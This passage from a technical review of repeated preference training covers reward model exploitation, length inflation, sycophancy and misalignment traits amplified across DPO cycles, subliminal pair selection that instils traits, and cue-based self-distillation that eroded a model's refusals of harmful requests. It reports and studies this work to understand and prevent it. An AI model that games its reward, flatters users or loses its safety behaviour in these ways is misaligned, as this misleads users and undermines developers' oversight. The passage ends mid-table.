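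The mathematics also proves less than the name "alignment collapse" suggests. The derivation shows that ordinary training omits a term, but the researchers' proof that this leads to a poor outcome covers only an idealised linear reward model. The derivation also assumes that the reward model has a single best fit, a condition that failed at all 81 points they checked in a small neural network.

### Testing the remedy

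Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the steering term to the training objective. Calculating it exactly would mean inverting a matrix far too large for a real reward model, so they approximate it by

$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where $U$ is the answer's true quality and the last factor measures how sensitive its score is to the reward model's parameters. Overrated answers lose reward and underrated ones gain it. Since nobody knows $U$ in practice, a second version uses the change in an answer's score between the last two versions of the reward model. If the latest retraining lowered the score, the method assumes the answer was overrated and lowers its reward further.

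In a simulation that used vectors of ten numbers in place of text, ordinary training first approached the best answer and then drifted away, while FPO with access to the true quality came close to the best answer. Two simpler changes had much the same effect. Widening the reward model's two layers from 32 to 256 units largely removed the collapse. Keeping every past sample, instead of the latest 50, let ordinary training approach the best answer even with the small reward model, though keeping the latest 500 did not reliably help. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' results on keeping old comparisons.

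The experiment with a real language model was small enough to run on a laptop. Llama 3.2 1B wrote eight short answers to each of 500 prompts and learned to imitate the one with the highest reward. Another language model compared the trained models' answers to 817 questions that test truthfulness. FPO with the true preferences beat ordinary training by 440 to 256, with 121 ties. FPO without the true preferences won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties.

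The larger margin is hard to interpret. That version of FPO used the "true preferences" to choose which answer to imitate, and a developer who could do this would hardly need a reward model. These preferences came from a frozen copy of the same Llama model, which rated each answer by how likely it was to write that answer, so the correction may have worked partly by keeping the trained model close to its starting point. Some of the answers printed in the paper also decline to respond, such as one to a question about how much of the brain people use, and the final judge was instructed to penalise confident falsehoods.

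The version without true preferences is the fairer test, but its advantage is small and comes from a single training run. Gauthier and colleagues do not report how the untrained model did on the same comparison, so it is unclear whether ordinary training made the model worse.

### Longer answers

In practice, exploitation is easiest to observe in the length of answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, ran three rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. After the first round, they used a 34-billion-parameter reward model to choose between its answers. They never retrained the reward model, so the experiment shows the effect of repeated rounds when the reward model stays fixed.

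They compared ordinary DPO with a version that penalises length from the second round on. Writing $m$ for the DPO margin, as before, the penalised loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens and $\alpha$ is 0.02. Under ordinary DPO, every pair starts a round with a weight of 0.5 in the gradient. With the penalty, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.12, and a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter starts with 0.88. The model therefore learns about seven times as much from the second pair.

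The first two columns of results are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the last is the win rate on Arena-Hard.

| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled | Average length (characters) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 17.7% | 1,376 | 13.0% |
| DPO on the first round's pairs only | 30.4% | 29.6% | – | 22.1% |
| Three rounds, no penalty | 57.6% | 45.5% | about 5,600 | 18.1% |
| Three rounds, length penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% | 2,045 | 20.7% |

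Training without the penalty looks better by the ordinary win rate but worse by the length-controlled win rate, which comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the calculation. A logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the question, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The length-controlled rate is the average of these predictions after the effect of length is removed. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

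The correction is imperfect: in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a single model's length-controlled rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the answer length specified in its instructions. The five-point difference between Liu and colleagues' two methods is smaller than that six-point spread, so it is weak evidence that the penalty improved the content. The penalty was still useful because answers without it were nearly three times as long and padded with repetition and needlessly complicated reasoning.

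Most of the improvement remained after correcting for length. Three rounds without the length penalty still raised the length-controlled rate from 17.7% to 45.5%, so either the answers had improved or they had come to suit the judge in some other way. Arena-Hard results give some reason to suspect the latter, because both three-round models scored below the model trained only on the first round's pairs. Accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell, from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third, even with the length penalty.

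In AIPO too, more rounds raised scores and lengthened answers. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to the similarity of a model's own answers, since reward models have trouble ranking similar answers correctly. On a scale where 1 means identical, the chosen and rejected answers from the model itself scored 0.86, compared with 0.64 for answers from outside models.

The proposed remedy gives more weight to pairs on which the reference model and the reward model agree. The new loss adds a likelihood term and replaces the margin $m$ with $m - \alpha\beta s_{\text{ref}}$, where $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's log-probability for the chosen answer minus that for the rejected one. Longer answers usually have lower log-probabilities, so the new margin also tends to reduce the weight of pairs with a longer chosen answer. Adding only the likelihood term to DPO made little difference.

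The results depended on the starting model. With Mistral 7B, AIPO reached a win rate of 37.8%, which dropped to 29.6% after correction for length. With Llama 3 8B, it reached 45.3%, or 46.2% after correction. Shen and colleagues found that stronger starting models generally had less trouble with length, which is encouraging for highly capable models, although the training data and method also mattered.

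### Can new comparisons keep up?

The clearest evidence that rounds help comes from the runs in which Wolf and colleagues trained each reward model on only the latest comparisons and restarted the language model every time. The fourth round had no more data than the first and the same starting point, but its comparisons covered answers from a model already trained against a reward model. The gold score now stayed positive at divergences where it had previously collapsed. The reward model evidently learned something from comparisons of exploitative answers that it had not learned from comparisons of ordinary ones.

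However, new comparisons can only cover answers the language model still writes. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that if a model gives the best answer a very low probability, ordinary sampling may never produce it. Suppose good answers of some kind have fallen to one in 10,000. A round with two answers to each of 1,000 prompts has only an 18% chance of including one. The comparisons may show that the model's new habit is bad without showing what would be better. This may partly explain why the runs that continued from an overoptimised model failed to recover, and it is a good reason to restart or to keep old comparisons.

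More rounds may also leave some errors untouched. A reward model can be wrong about unusual answers, which new comparisons can fix. It can also be slightly wrong at random about all answers, so that the highest-scoring ones tend to be those it overrates. If half the variation in its scores is random error, an answer that scores 10 points above average is typically only 5 points better than average. Under some additional assumptions, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) predicts that iterated RLHF will reduce the errors on unusual answers but not the effect of random error. The small gap that remained after Wolf and colleagues' fourth round is consistent with this prediction.

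The evidence so far favours, on balance, collecting new comparisons, provided that developers keep the old ones and do not build each round on an overoptimised model. The steering problem was worst when the reward model was small or forgot its earlier data, and developers can address both by using more computation. But the evidence comes from language models with at most about a billion parameters and from judges whose verdicts were correct by definition. People who cannot fully check a very capable model's answers may prefer the longer or more confident one in every round, and a reward model retrained on their comparisons would learn that preference more thoroughly each time.

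## Trait amplification when newer answers are always preferred

If people favour a quality such as flattery in every round, repeated training might exaggerate it until it dominates a model's answers. Roe and colleagues tested a simplified version of this process without a reward model or judge. They planted a trait in a model, trained later models on its output, and measured whether the trait grew. It usually stayed about the same or faded, so they call the process mostly "idempotent", meaning that repeating it has no further effect. The main exception was when they used DPO, started each round from the newest model, and always marked that model's answers as preferred over the original model's.

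### Planting a trait and scoring it

The researchers instilled each of seven traits by training an initial model on a small set of examples. The traits included superstitious optimism (which they call "lucky"), mystical bliss, misanthropy, sycophancy and misalignment. For misalignment, they used examples of risky financial advice. One sycophantic example calls a user's decision to replace all their books with rocks a "genius move".

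In each later round, or cycle, they trained a model on the previous model's output. GPT-4o-mini then scored the new model's answers to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100. A run counts as amplification if it scores at least 15 points above the model just after the trait was planted, in any one cycle from the fourth onward. A rise from 30 to 46 in the fifth cycle is enough, even if the score drops back to 30 in the sixth. Because this definition is easy to meet, the low counts for imitation are more reassuring.

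### Imitation rarely amplifies a trait

In the simplest experiments, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the initial model in each cycle to imitate the previous model's answers to requests for advice. Whether a trait grew depended on tiny details of the setup. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the luck trait grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 answers per cycle. With 26 planted examples, it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets preserved traits better, and the bliss trait lasted for at least 20 cycles, but it did not grow.

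Roe and colleagues also had models write free-form documents, to imitate how machine-written text on the web ends up in training data. Traits were amplified in 12 of 270 trials. In one case, misalignment grew in a 32-billion-parameter model that trained on 30 documents per cycle, but not with 50.

When the researchers repeated a selection of the amplified imitation runs with new random seeds, 43 of 170 repeats amplified again. When they also replanted the trait, only one of 170 did. That result makes the effect look more fragile than it is, because replanting often failed. For hopelessness, going from 14 planted examples to 16 raised the trait score from about 5 to about 40, so a small chance variation could leave nothing to amplify. Without replanting, the results varied widely between traits. In the standard set-up, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 repeats, and the luck trait in none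 of 20.

An earlier experiment, reported in Wang's *Bias Amplification* (2025), had a more worrying result. GPT-2 leaned further to the political right with each round of training on its own output, even with measures that limited model collapse. A theory in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) may reconcile the two findings. It treats each generation as a learner that starts with its own biases and draws conclusions from its predecessor's output, and it predicts that those starting biases will grow. In Roe and colleagues' imitation runs, every generation started from the initial model, which mostly lacked the planted trait, so under this theory we would expect the trait to fade. GPT-2's political lean may have been there from the beginning, which would explain why it grew.

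Continuing to train the previous model, instead of starting afresh, did not make imitation much more dangerous. When Roe and colleagues did this, they found no significant amplification with documents and the same erratic pattern with hopeless answers. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared the two starting points in a small StableLM model trained on its own text, and the results matched.

Liu and Han also found that reusing a random seed can amplify a habit by accident. Some software uses the same random draws for every prompt in a batch if the user sets a seed. When Liu and Han reused one seed in every generation, the share of distinct four-word sequences in StableLM's text fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations, and a single phrase appeared in every sample. Changing the seed each time kept the share at 0.95. The phrase still opened 46% of samples after they gave each prompt its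 own seed, so training had also changed the model's parameters to favor it. Anyone who measures amplification should rule out this cause first.

### DPO with the newest answers as the chosen ones

The DPO experiments used the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and worked as follows.

1. To plant a trait, the researchers made 100 pairs. An example of the trait was the chosen answer, and the initial model's answer to the same prompt was the rejected one.
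2. The newest model answered between 40 and 160 new prompts. Its answers became the chosen ones.
3. The initial model answered the same prompts. Its answers became the rejected ones.
4. DPO trained the newest model on these pairs, with a frozen copy of that model as the reference.
5. The next cycle began again at step 2 with the updated model.

Luck and bliss grew strongly, in some runs to the top of the scale. In the main set of luck runs, the trait grew whenever each cycle had at least 80 pairs. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all, though the researchers suspect that harsher settings or more data would change that. Their blog summary also lists sycophancy among the traits that grew, but the paper's DPO experiments cover only these four.

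The trait was barely visible after the first stage of DPO. Scores in the early cycles were close to the initial model's, but the answers differed enough for later cycles to amplify the difference. A safety test on the planted model would probably have found nothing unusual.

### Why the difference compounds

A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters so much. Let $d_j$ be the log-odds that the model shows the trait after cycle $j$, minus the initial model's log-odds. Suppose that one cycle of DPO moves the model by $k$ times the difference between the sources of its chosen and rejected answers. Then

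$$\text{continuing: } d_{j+1} = (1+k)\,d_j \qquad\qquad \text{restarting: } d_{j+1} = k\,d_j$$

A model that continues training from the previous round adds to the difference it already has, while a model that restarts has to relearn the whole difference from the preference pairs.

Roe and colleagues also tried taking the rejected answers from the model two cycles back instead of the initial model. In that case, $d_{j+1} = d_j + k(d_j - d_{j-1})$. The table uses invented numbers, with $k = 0.5$ and an initial model that shows the trait in 5% of its answers.

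| Method | Planted | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, reject the initial model's answers | 13% | 19% | 33% | 61% | 89% |
| Continue, reject more recent answers | 13% | 19% | 23% | 26% | 27% |
| Restart, reject the initial model's answers | 13% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

In the experiments, luck still amplified reliably when the rejected answers were more recent. Roe and colleagues explain that this should happen whenever the model that wrote the rejected answers shows less of the trait than the model that wrote the chosen ones. Updating the rejected answers may slow the growth, as in the table, but it does not remove the cause.

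When the researchers restarted from the initial model in each cycle, luck and misanthropy mostly stayed near their original levels. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset in every cycle. The luck score then rose until the second cycle and stopped. (Their appendix describes the increase as slight.)

Stronger training might produce such an exception because, in this calculation, restarting also amplifies the trait when $k$ is greater than 1. If DPO minimised its loss perfectly, $k$ would be $1/\beta$, which is 10 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Restarting therefore protects a model only because real training stops long before the loss reaches its minimum, and a higher learning rate or more pairs would bring training closer to that minimum. The calculation does not explain why growth stopped after the second cycle.

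### Restarting as a defence

The evidence for restarting is encouraging but limited. The paper reports restart results for luck and misanthropy but not for bliss, which grew strongly when training continued. The planted trait was also barely visible at first, so the experiment does not show whether restarting would stop a trait that is already strong.

Continuing also involves more training in total. With two pairs per update, a cycle of 160 pairs takes 80 updates. A restarted model is therefore at most 80 updates from the initial model, while a continued model moves up to 80 updates further each cycle. Roe and colleagues partly controlled for this by giving restarted models 600 pairs per cycle at a constant learning rate. The scores still rose only slightly, so the amount of training is probably not the whole explanation.

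In their blog summary, Roe and colleagues call restarting the "cleanest defense" they have evidence for, but they think it is probably unrealistic because it would stop developers from making cumulative improvements. The calculation supports this worry, since restarting shrinks wanted and unwanted differences alike.

Less may be lost if improvements can carry over in the data, as they do in Llama 3's supervised training and in iterative label refinement. Both bring in new judgements each time, so their progress does not depend on the model's own drift. Roe and colleagues also recommend the less drastic option of limiting how many DPO cycles build on one another and tracking traits that human graders tend to like, such as exaggerated positivity. They also suggest training the model partly to imitate a fixed, carefully chosen dataset, but have not tested this.

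### Coherent sentences in repetitive answers

Amplification usually damaged the text. In one imitation run, a model with a luck score near the maximum wrote almost nothing but emojis. Models that DPO had made blissful kept fairly high coherence scores from GPT-4o-mini, but their average sentence length fell sharply by the fourth cycle. Their answers were still long but consisted of many brief, soothing statements, such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore."

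A coherence score can miss this because the grader sees only one answer at a time, so it can't detect that the model answers every question in the same style. Each sentence is grammatical and related to the user's problem, but an answer can be coherent without giving any practical help.

Roe and colleagues see the damage as a natural safeguard, because a developer probably wouldn't release a model that writes like this. That seems right for emojis and bliss but less so for sycophancy. In their imitation runs, the most sycophantic models remained superficially fluent while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication. The praise followed a repetitive template, but a user who saw only one answer might not notice.

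The researchers also measured how varied the output was, using the branching factor. For each prompt, they sampled five answers and calculated

$$\hat B = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\left[-\frac{1}{T_m}\sum_{t=1}^{T_m}\log p_t^{(m)}\right]\right)$$

where $T_m$ is the number of tokens in answer $m$ and $p_t^{(m)}$ is the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote at position $t$. If every token had a probability of one half, the branching factor would be 2, as though the model had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

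The branching factor rose as luck grew, so these models were not simply settling on a few stock answers. It later fell sharply in the three runs that lost the most coherence, all of which used many pairs per cycle and a low beta. A falling branching factor may therefore warn of a breakdown, but most of the amplification would already have happened by then.

High variety does not guarantee good text either. In one of Liu and Han's experiments, an IBM Granite model's output degenerated into word salad and then strings of punctuation, while nearly all its four-word sequences remained distinct. Tracking sentence length, variety and coherence together, and reading some of the answers, would catch more problems than any one of these measures.

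### What a judge can filter out

Labelling answers by which model wrote them, as MACPO and delta learning do, rewards every consistent difference between the two models. If the newer model is more accurate and also more flattering, the next model learns both. DRIFT, which has no judge, runs the same risk when it pairs new positives with old negatives. Temporal Self-Rewarding may too, because its judge is the model being trained and could share the trait.

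A judge therefore helps only if it gives lower scores to answers that show the unwanted trait. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how to check this in advance, by measuring whether a reward model scores agreement with a user's mistaken view above a correction. On prompts where it did, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common, and the increase was larger when there were more answers to pick from. On prompts where the reward model scored the correction higher, the same selection made sycophancy less common.

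Some differences may be invisible to a judge who reads one pair at a time. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) score each pair by how much an instruction to show some trait strengthens a model's preference for the chosen answer. For example, if the chosen answer's log-probability is 4.0 higher than the rejected one's without the instruction and 4.6 higher with it, the pair scores 0.6 before an adjustment for length. The highest-scoring pairs look unrelated to the trait, yet training on them with DPO instils it, even in other models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that 25,000 pairs selected this way from 740,000 made models more sycophantic or misaligned than a random selection did.

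Those researchers picked the pairs on purpose, so the result does not show that ordinary data has this effect. But in a loop like Roe and colleagues', one model writes all the chosen answers, so any of its traits could leave faint traces in every pair. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) provides some support for this. Models trained on paraphrases by a model with a favourite animal picked up the preference about as strongly when the text contradicted it (18.1 points for dolphins) as when the text was unrelated (19.1 points). The paper suggests that testing the model that writes the data may work better than filtering its content. In repeated DPO, that would mean comparing each new model with the initial one before using its answers. The comparison would need many more than 12 questions, since the early differences can be very small.

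A biased judge can also start the process. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". During training, the habit also grew in answers without the personality, at nearly the same relative rate. The data later used to teach GPT-5.5 by imitation contained many more mentions of these creatures.

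OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so its coding tool needed an explicit instruction to suppress the habit. OpenAI does not report how much of the spread came from the reward and how much from reusing model output. It is reassuring that staff and users noticed the habit, but words like "goblin" are much easier to search for than flattery.

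### Larger models and a harmless cue

No independent group appears to have repeated the DPO experiment. It used a single 4-billion-parameter model, small datasets and exaggerated examples of each trait, and no one judged the quality of the answers. Roe and colleagues say in their blog summary that they chose such artificial conditions because they had seen no amplification in more realistic ones. That earlier result is some evidence against accidental amplification, though only at a small scale.

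The closest later experiment gives reason to worry about larger models. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) had a model answer prompts with a harmless cue added, such as the word "Excellent", then trained it to give the same answers without the cue. The updated model supplied the answers for the next step. The prompts were 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely. After many steps, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model complied with 97% of a separate set of harmful requests, up from 31%. When the cue was "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same.

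This is a form of imitation, but it differs from the kind that Roe and colleagues found mostly harmless. The cue slightly changes what the model would write, especially in the first few tokens. Training makes that change permanent, and the cue then shifts the updated model again. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that small shifts build up this way. If so, the process resembles continual DPO, where each cycle also shifts a model that has kept the earlier shifts.

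The effect grew steadily with model size. Compliance rose by 64 percentage points in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and fell in the smallest version. The researchers think larger models respond more strongly to cues. They reported the point in training with the worst safety scores, so these figures are worst cases rather than typical final results. Specially selected harmless prompts caused the problem, but randomly generated ones did not. No one seems to have tested whether trait amplification under DPO also increases with size. If it does, experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model will understate the risk for stronger models.

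## A mathematical model of repeated rounds

The results of the trait experiments depended heavily on whether each cycle continued from the newest model or restarted from the first. Chen and colleagues studied choices of this kind mathematically in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (February 2026). They represented the language model as a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer to a single prompt, and worked out how repeated rounds of preference training would change the list. Depending on the settings, the probabilities settle into a mixture of answers, concentrate on one answer, or keep circling without settling.

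### Identity preference optimisation

Most of the results concern identity preference optimisation (IPO), a close relative of DPO. Suppose a prompt has $K$ possible answers. The preference matrix $P$ is a table with $K$ rows and $K$ columns, whose entry $P_{ij}$ is the probability that a judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$. The answers in each comparison come from a sampling distribution $\mu$, so the win rate of answer $i$ against a typical opponent is

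$$(P\mu)_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_j$$

IPO looks for the model whose answers have the highest average win rate, after a penalty for moving away from the reference model. That model is

$$\pi(i) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\,\exp\big(\beta\,(P\mu)_i\big)$$

DPO's ideal model has the same form, with a hidden reward in place of the win rate. The two differ most when the judge nearly always agrees with itself. A win rate cannot exceed 1, but under the Bradley-Terry model an answer that always wins has an infinitely higher reward than its rival, and no penalty can hold DPO back. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) gives this as the case for IPO. For each pair, IPO's loss is

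$$\Big(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \frac{\beta}{2}\Big)^2$$

so the model loses by overshooting the target gap as well as by falling short of it. The same paper objects that IPO's penalty can fail too, because real data almost never contains enough comparisons to determine a single best model. Chen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that every possible answer sometimes comes up for comparison and that the judge's exact preferences are known.

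Beta here is one divided by the usual beta, so a DPO beta of 0.1 becomes 10. A larger beta therefore makes each update more aggressive.

### Three settings and a two-answer example

Two further settings describe how one round feeds into the next. Alpha is how closely the reference follows the current model: at 0 the reference is always the initial model, and at 1 it is always the newest. Lambda is the share of on-policy data. The rest comes from a fixed source $\pi_0$, such as an older model. The update rule is

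$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \;\propto\; \pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\big(\beta\,(P\mu_t)_i\big), \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_0$$

Take two answers, a judge that prefers the first 70% of the time, and an initial model that gives each answer half the time. The first answer wins 50% of comparisons with itself and 70% with the second. The second wins 30% with the first and 50% with itself. The first answer's win rate is therefore 0.2 higher whatever the mix of opponents. With beta at 5, each round adds 1 to the log-odds of the first answer. The model also keeps a share alpha of the log-odds it had before, so

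$$r_{t+1} = \alpha\, r_t + 1$$

and the log-odds approach $1/(1-\alpha)$ if alpha is below 1. The table gives the probability of the preferred answer.

| Alpha | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 82% | 85% | 87% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 87% | 94% | 98% | 99.995% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 95% | 99.3% | 100% |

All four models learn from the same preferences with the same beta and differ only in their reference. After one round, they are indistinguishable.

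### Concentration on the preferred answer

Chen and colleagues prove that much the same happens with many answers if the preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that one ranking fits all the preferences and a preference never gets weaker as two answers get further apart in the ranking. For example, a judge that prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time must prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. Every Bradley-Terry judge has strongly transitive preferences.

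If it is also true that no two answers do equally well against every opponent, setting alpha to 1 drives the top answer's probability towards 100% and the entropy towards zero. With alpha below 1, the entropy does not fall to zero, because the probabilities keep being pulled back towards those of the initial model. But the top answer's final lead grows with $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, so a fixed anchor limits the concentration but does not prevent it.

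Probability concentrates on the answer the judge prefers, so this failure reduces diversity before it reduces quality. When a question has one right answer and the judge is reliable, this may do no harm, since giving that answer 99.3% of the time is better than giving it 73% of the time. The harm is clearer when 70% means that seven people in ten prefer the first answer. A model at 73% gives the other three the answer they prefer about a quarter of the time, while a model at 99.3% almost never does. If the judge favors flattery, the model concentrates on the flattering answer.

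The researchers go further and write that a more diverse reference cannot prevent concentration in the long run, because the influence of any fixed source fades over the rounds. That holds when alpha is 1, but at lower values the reference keeps its full influence. If the initial model in the example gave the preferred answer only a 12% chance (a log-odds of −2), then with alpha at 0.5 the model would settle at 50% instead of 88%.

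### What on-policy data changes

Chen and colleagues also conclude that more on-policy data strengthens concentration. Their theorem has $\beta\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ where the text above has $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, but the extra $\lambda$ looks like a mistake. It enters the proof in a formula that should follow directly from the update rule, where $\beta$ is not multiplied by $\lambda$, and their parallel theorem for DPO does not have it. In the two-answer example, $\lambda$ makes no difference, and in their own simulations, more on-policy data slightly raised the final entropy.

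The effect of on-policy data seems to depend on what data it replaces. Suppose a judge prefers A to B 70% of the time, A beats junk 99% of the time, and B beats junk 98% of the time. If nine-tenths of the sampled answers are junk and the rest are split evenly between A and B, A's win rate is only 0.029 higher than B's, because most comparisons are against junk, which both almost always beat. If the samples contain only A and B, the difference is 0.2, and each round separates them about seven times as much. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for a single round of IPO when a few good answers compete and a long tail of bad ones loses to all of them. But on-policy data can slow concentration if the best answers are nearly tied with one another and differ mainly in how reliably they beat weak ones.

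On-policy data also has benefits. Shi, Zhou and Du prove in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* that a sampler that follows the model in training can make DPO converge much faster than uniform sampling. Uniform sampling shrinks the error by a constant factor at each step, while their sampler roughly squares it, so an error of 0.1 could fall to 0.01 and then to 0.0001. Their analysis assumes exact gradients, but real training only estimates them.

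The other benefit concerns quality, and it shows why strong transitivity matters. Suppose a judge prefers A to both B and C, but only 55% of the time, and prefers B to C 95% of the time. A is the best answer in the sense that it beats each of the others. But if the comparisons come from a fixed source that gives each answer equally often, B has a win rate of 63% and A only 53%, because B beats C so often. With alpha at 1 and beta at 5, a model that starts with equal probabilities gives B 92% of the time after five rounds and approaches 100% with more rounds, so concentration reduces quality as well as diversity.

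With only on-policy data, B still leads at first. But C soon becomes rare and B common, so A is increasingly compared with B, which it beats. A overtakes B in the fifth round and eventually takes nearly all the probability. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a single round, no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO rank such an all-round winner first for every set of preferences, though for any given set some distribution does.

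### Preferences that form a cycle

Sometimes no answer beats all the others. A judge may prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter. Judges who disagree with each other can produce the same pattern. Suppose each of these preferences holds 80% of the time, a margin of 0.3 over an even split, as in a noisy game of rock-paper-scissors.

If the model gives A 40% of the time and the others 30% each, the on-policy win rates are 50% for A, 47% for B and 53% for C. C does best because it beats the most common answer, so training makes C more common. That raises the win rate of B, which beats C, and as B becomes more common, the win rate of A, which beats B. Training can keep shifting the model among the three answers indefinitely.

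When the initial model and the fixed source both give the three answers equally often, an even mixture reproduces itself from round to round. Chen and colleagues prove that a model near this mixture spirals away from it if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

where $a$ is the margin. With a margin of 0.3 and alpha at 0.9, the left side is 0.84 when beta times lambda is 1. The model still circles, but its distance from the even mixture shrinks by about 8% a round. When beta times lambda is 3, the left side is 1.08 and the distance grows by about 4% a round. The switch comes at about 2.5. With alpha at 1, any on-policy data at all is enough to make the mixture unstable.

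In the unstable case, a full cycle takes about twelve rounds near the even mixture. Llama 3's developers ran six rounds. In that many, a model would complete about half the cycle, and its developers might notice only a gradual change of style.

The researchers also give a condition that guarantees convergence from any starting point and for any preferences:

$$\alpha + \frac{\beta\lambda}{2}\,\big\lVert P - \tfrac12 \big\rVert < 1$$

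The double bars denote the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector, after one half is subtracted from every entry of the matrix. For the cycle above, this norm is about 0.52, so with alpha at 0.9 the guarantee holds only if beta times lambda is below about 0.38. When beta times lambda is 1, the earlier calculation shows that a model that starts near the even mixture returns to it, but this theorem does not establish whether a model that starts far away also does.

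The condition is also stricter than necessary in other ways. Chen and colleagues describe the norm as measuring the part of the preferences that can cause cycling, but ordinary one-way preferences also increase it. Two answers cannot form a cycle, yet the two-answer example with alpha at 0.5 and only on-policy data gives a value of exactly 1, so the guarantee does not apply even though the model settles at 88%. The norm also tends to grow with the number of answers, and a language model has a vast number of possible answers. For just a thousand ranked answers, each preferred 70% of the time to every answer below it, beta times lambda would have to be under about 0.016 even with alpha at 0.

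DPO is more prone to cycling than IPO with the same beta because it responds about four times as strongly to preferences near an even split. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a beta times lambda of 1 is enough to make DPO unstable. At DPO's common beta of 0.1 (10 on this scale) with only on-policy data, any margin above about 0.04 would make it unstable, even with a fixed reference. These figures assume that every round reaches its ideal endpoint.

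### Simulated rounds on HelpSteer

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset from Nvidia in which people scored answers separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four answers to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of answers, they picked one of the five qualities at random and converted the difference in scores into a preference, so that an answer one point ahead had a 73% chance of being preferred.

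This gave 4,924 strongly transitive matrices and 118 cyclic ones. The researchers ran the update rule on each for 3,000 rounds, starting from equal probabilities. They simulated policies over four answers and did not train a language model.

On the cyclic matrices, the swings in probability grew on average as alpha or beta times lambda increased, though the amount varied greatly between matrices. On the strongly transitive matrices, raising either setting drove the final entropy close to zero. The DPO version behaved similarly, except that alpha had little effect on the size of the swings and beta mattered most.

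The researchers also re-estimated two of the matrices from only five simulated votes per pair. The same kinds of behaviour appeared, but with aggressive settings, two estimates of the same matrix could produce very different behaviour. This is unsurprising because the majority of five votes goes against a 73% preference about one time in eight.

These tests confirm that the theory extends beyond hand-picked examples, but they are weaker evidence about real preferences than the size of the dataset suggests, because nobody compared the answers directly. The cycles come from scoring different pairs on different qualities, since scoring every pair on the same quality would always produce a consistent ranking. Even so, fewer than 2% of the matrices were cyclic, so concentration looks like the more common risk. The researchers also left out the 2,455 matrices, about a third, that were neither cyclic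 nor strongly transitive. Those are the cases where a model might concentrate on the wrong answer, as in the example with A, B and C.

### Distinct outputs over four rounds

*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, May 2026) reports measurements from a real language model. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to choose which of its 28 layers to update when it learns from a new passage of text. For each passage, the model wrote ten candidate lists, usually of up to ten layers. The researchers updated a copy of the model according to each list and scored the copy on questions about the passage. They then paired better lists with worse ones for IPO. Each round used 50 passages, and the newest model became the next round's reference, which corresponds to an alpha of 1.

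They recorded how many different lists the model wrote for 100 test passages, and how accurately it answered questions about each passage just after learning it. One version of the score rewarded only learning the new passage, and the other also penalised forgetting earlier ones. In some runs the model chose among 56 half-layers ("modules") instead of whole layers.

| Choice and score | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
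|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers, learning and forgetting | 64 lists; 34.3% | 82; 35.4% | 39; 33.5% | 5; 36.5% |
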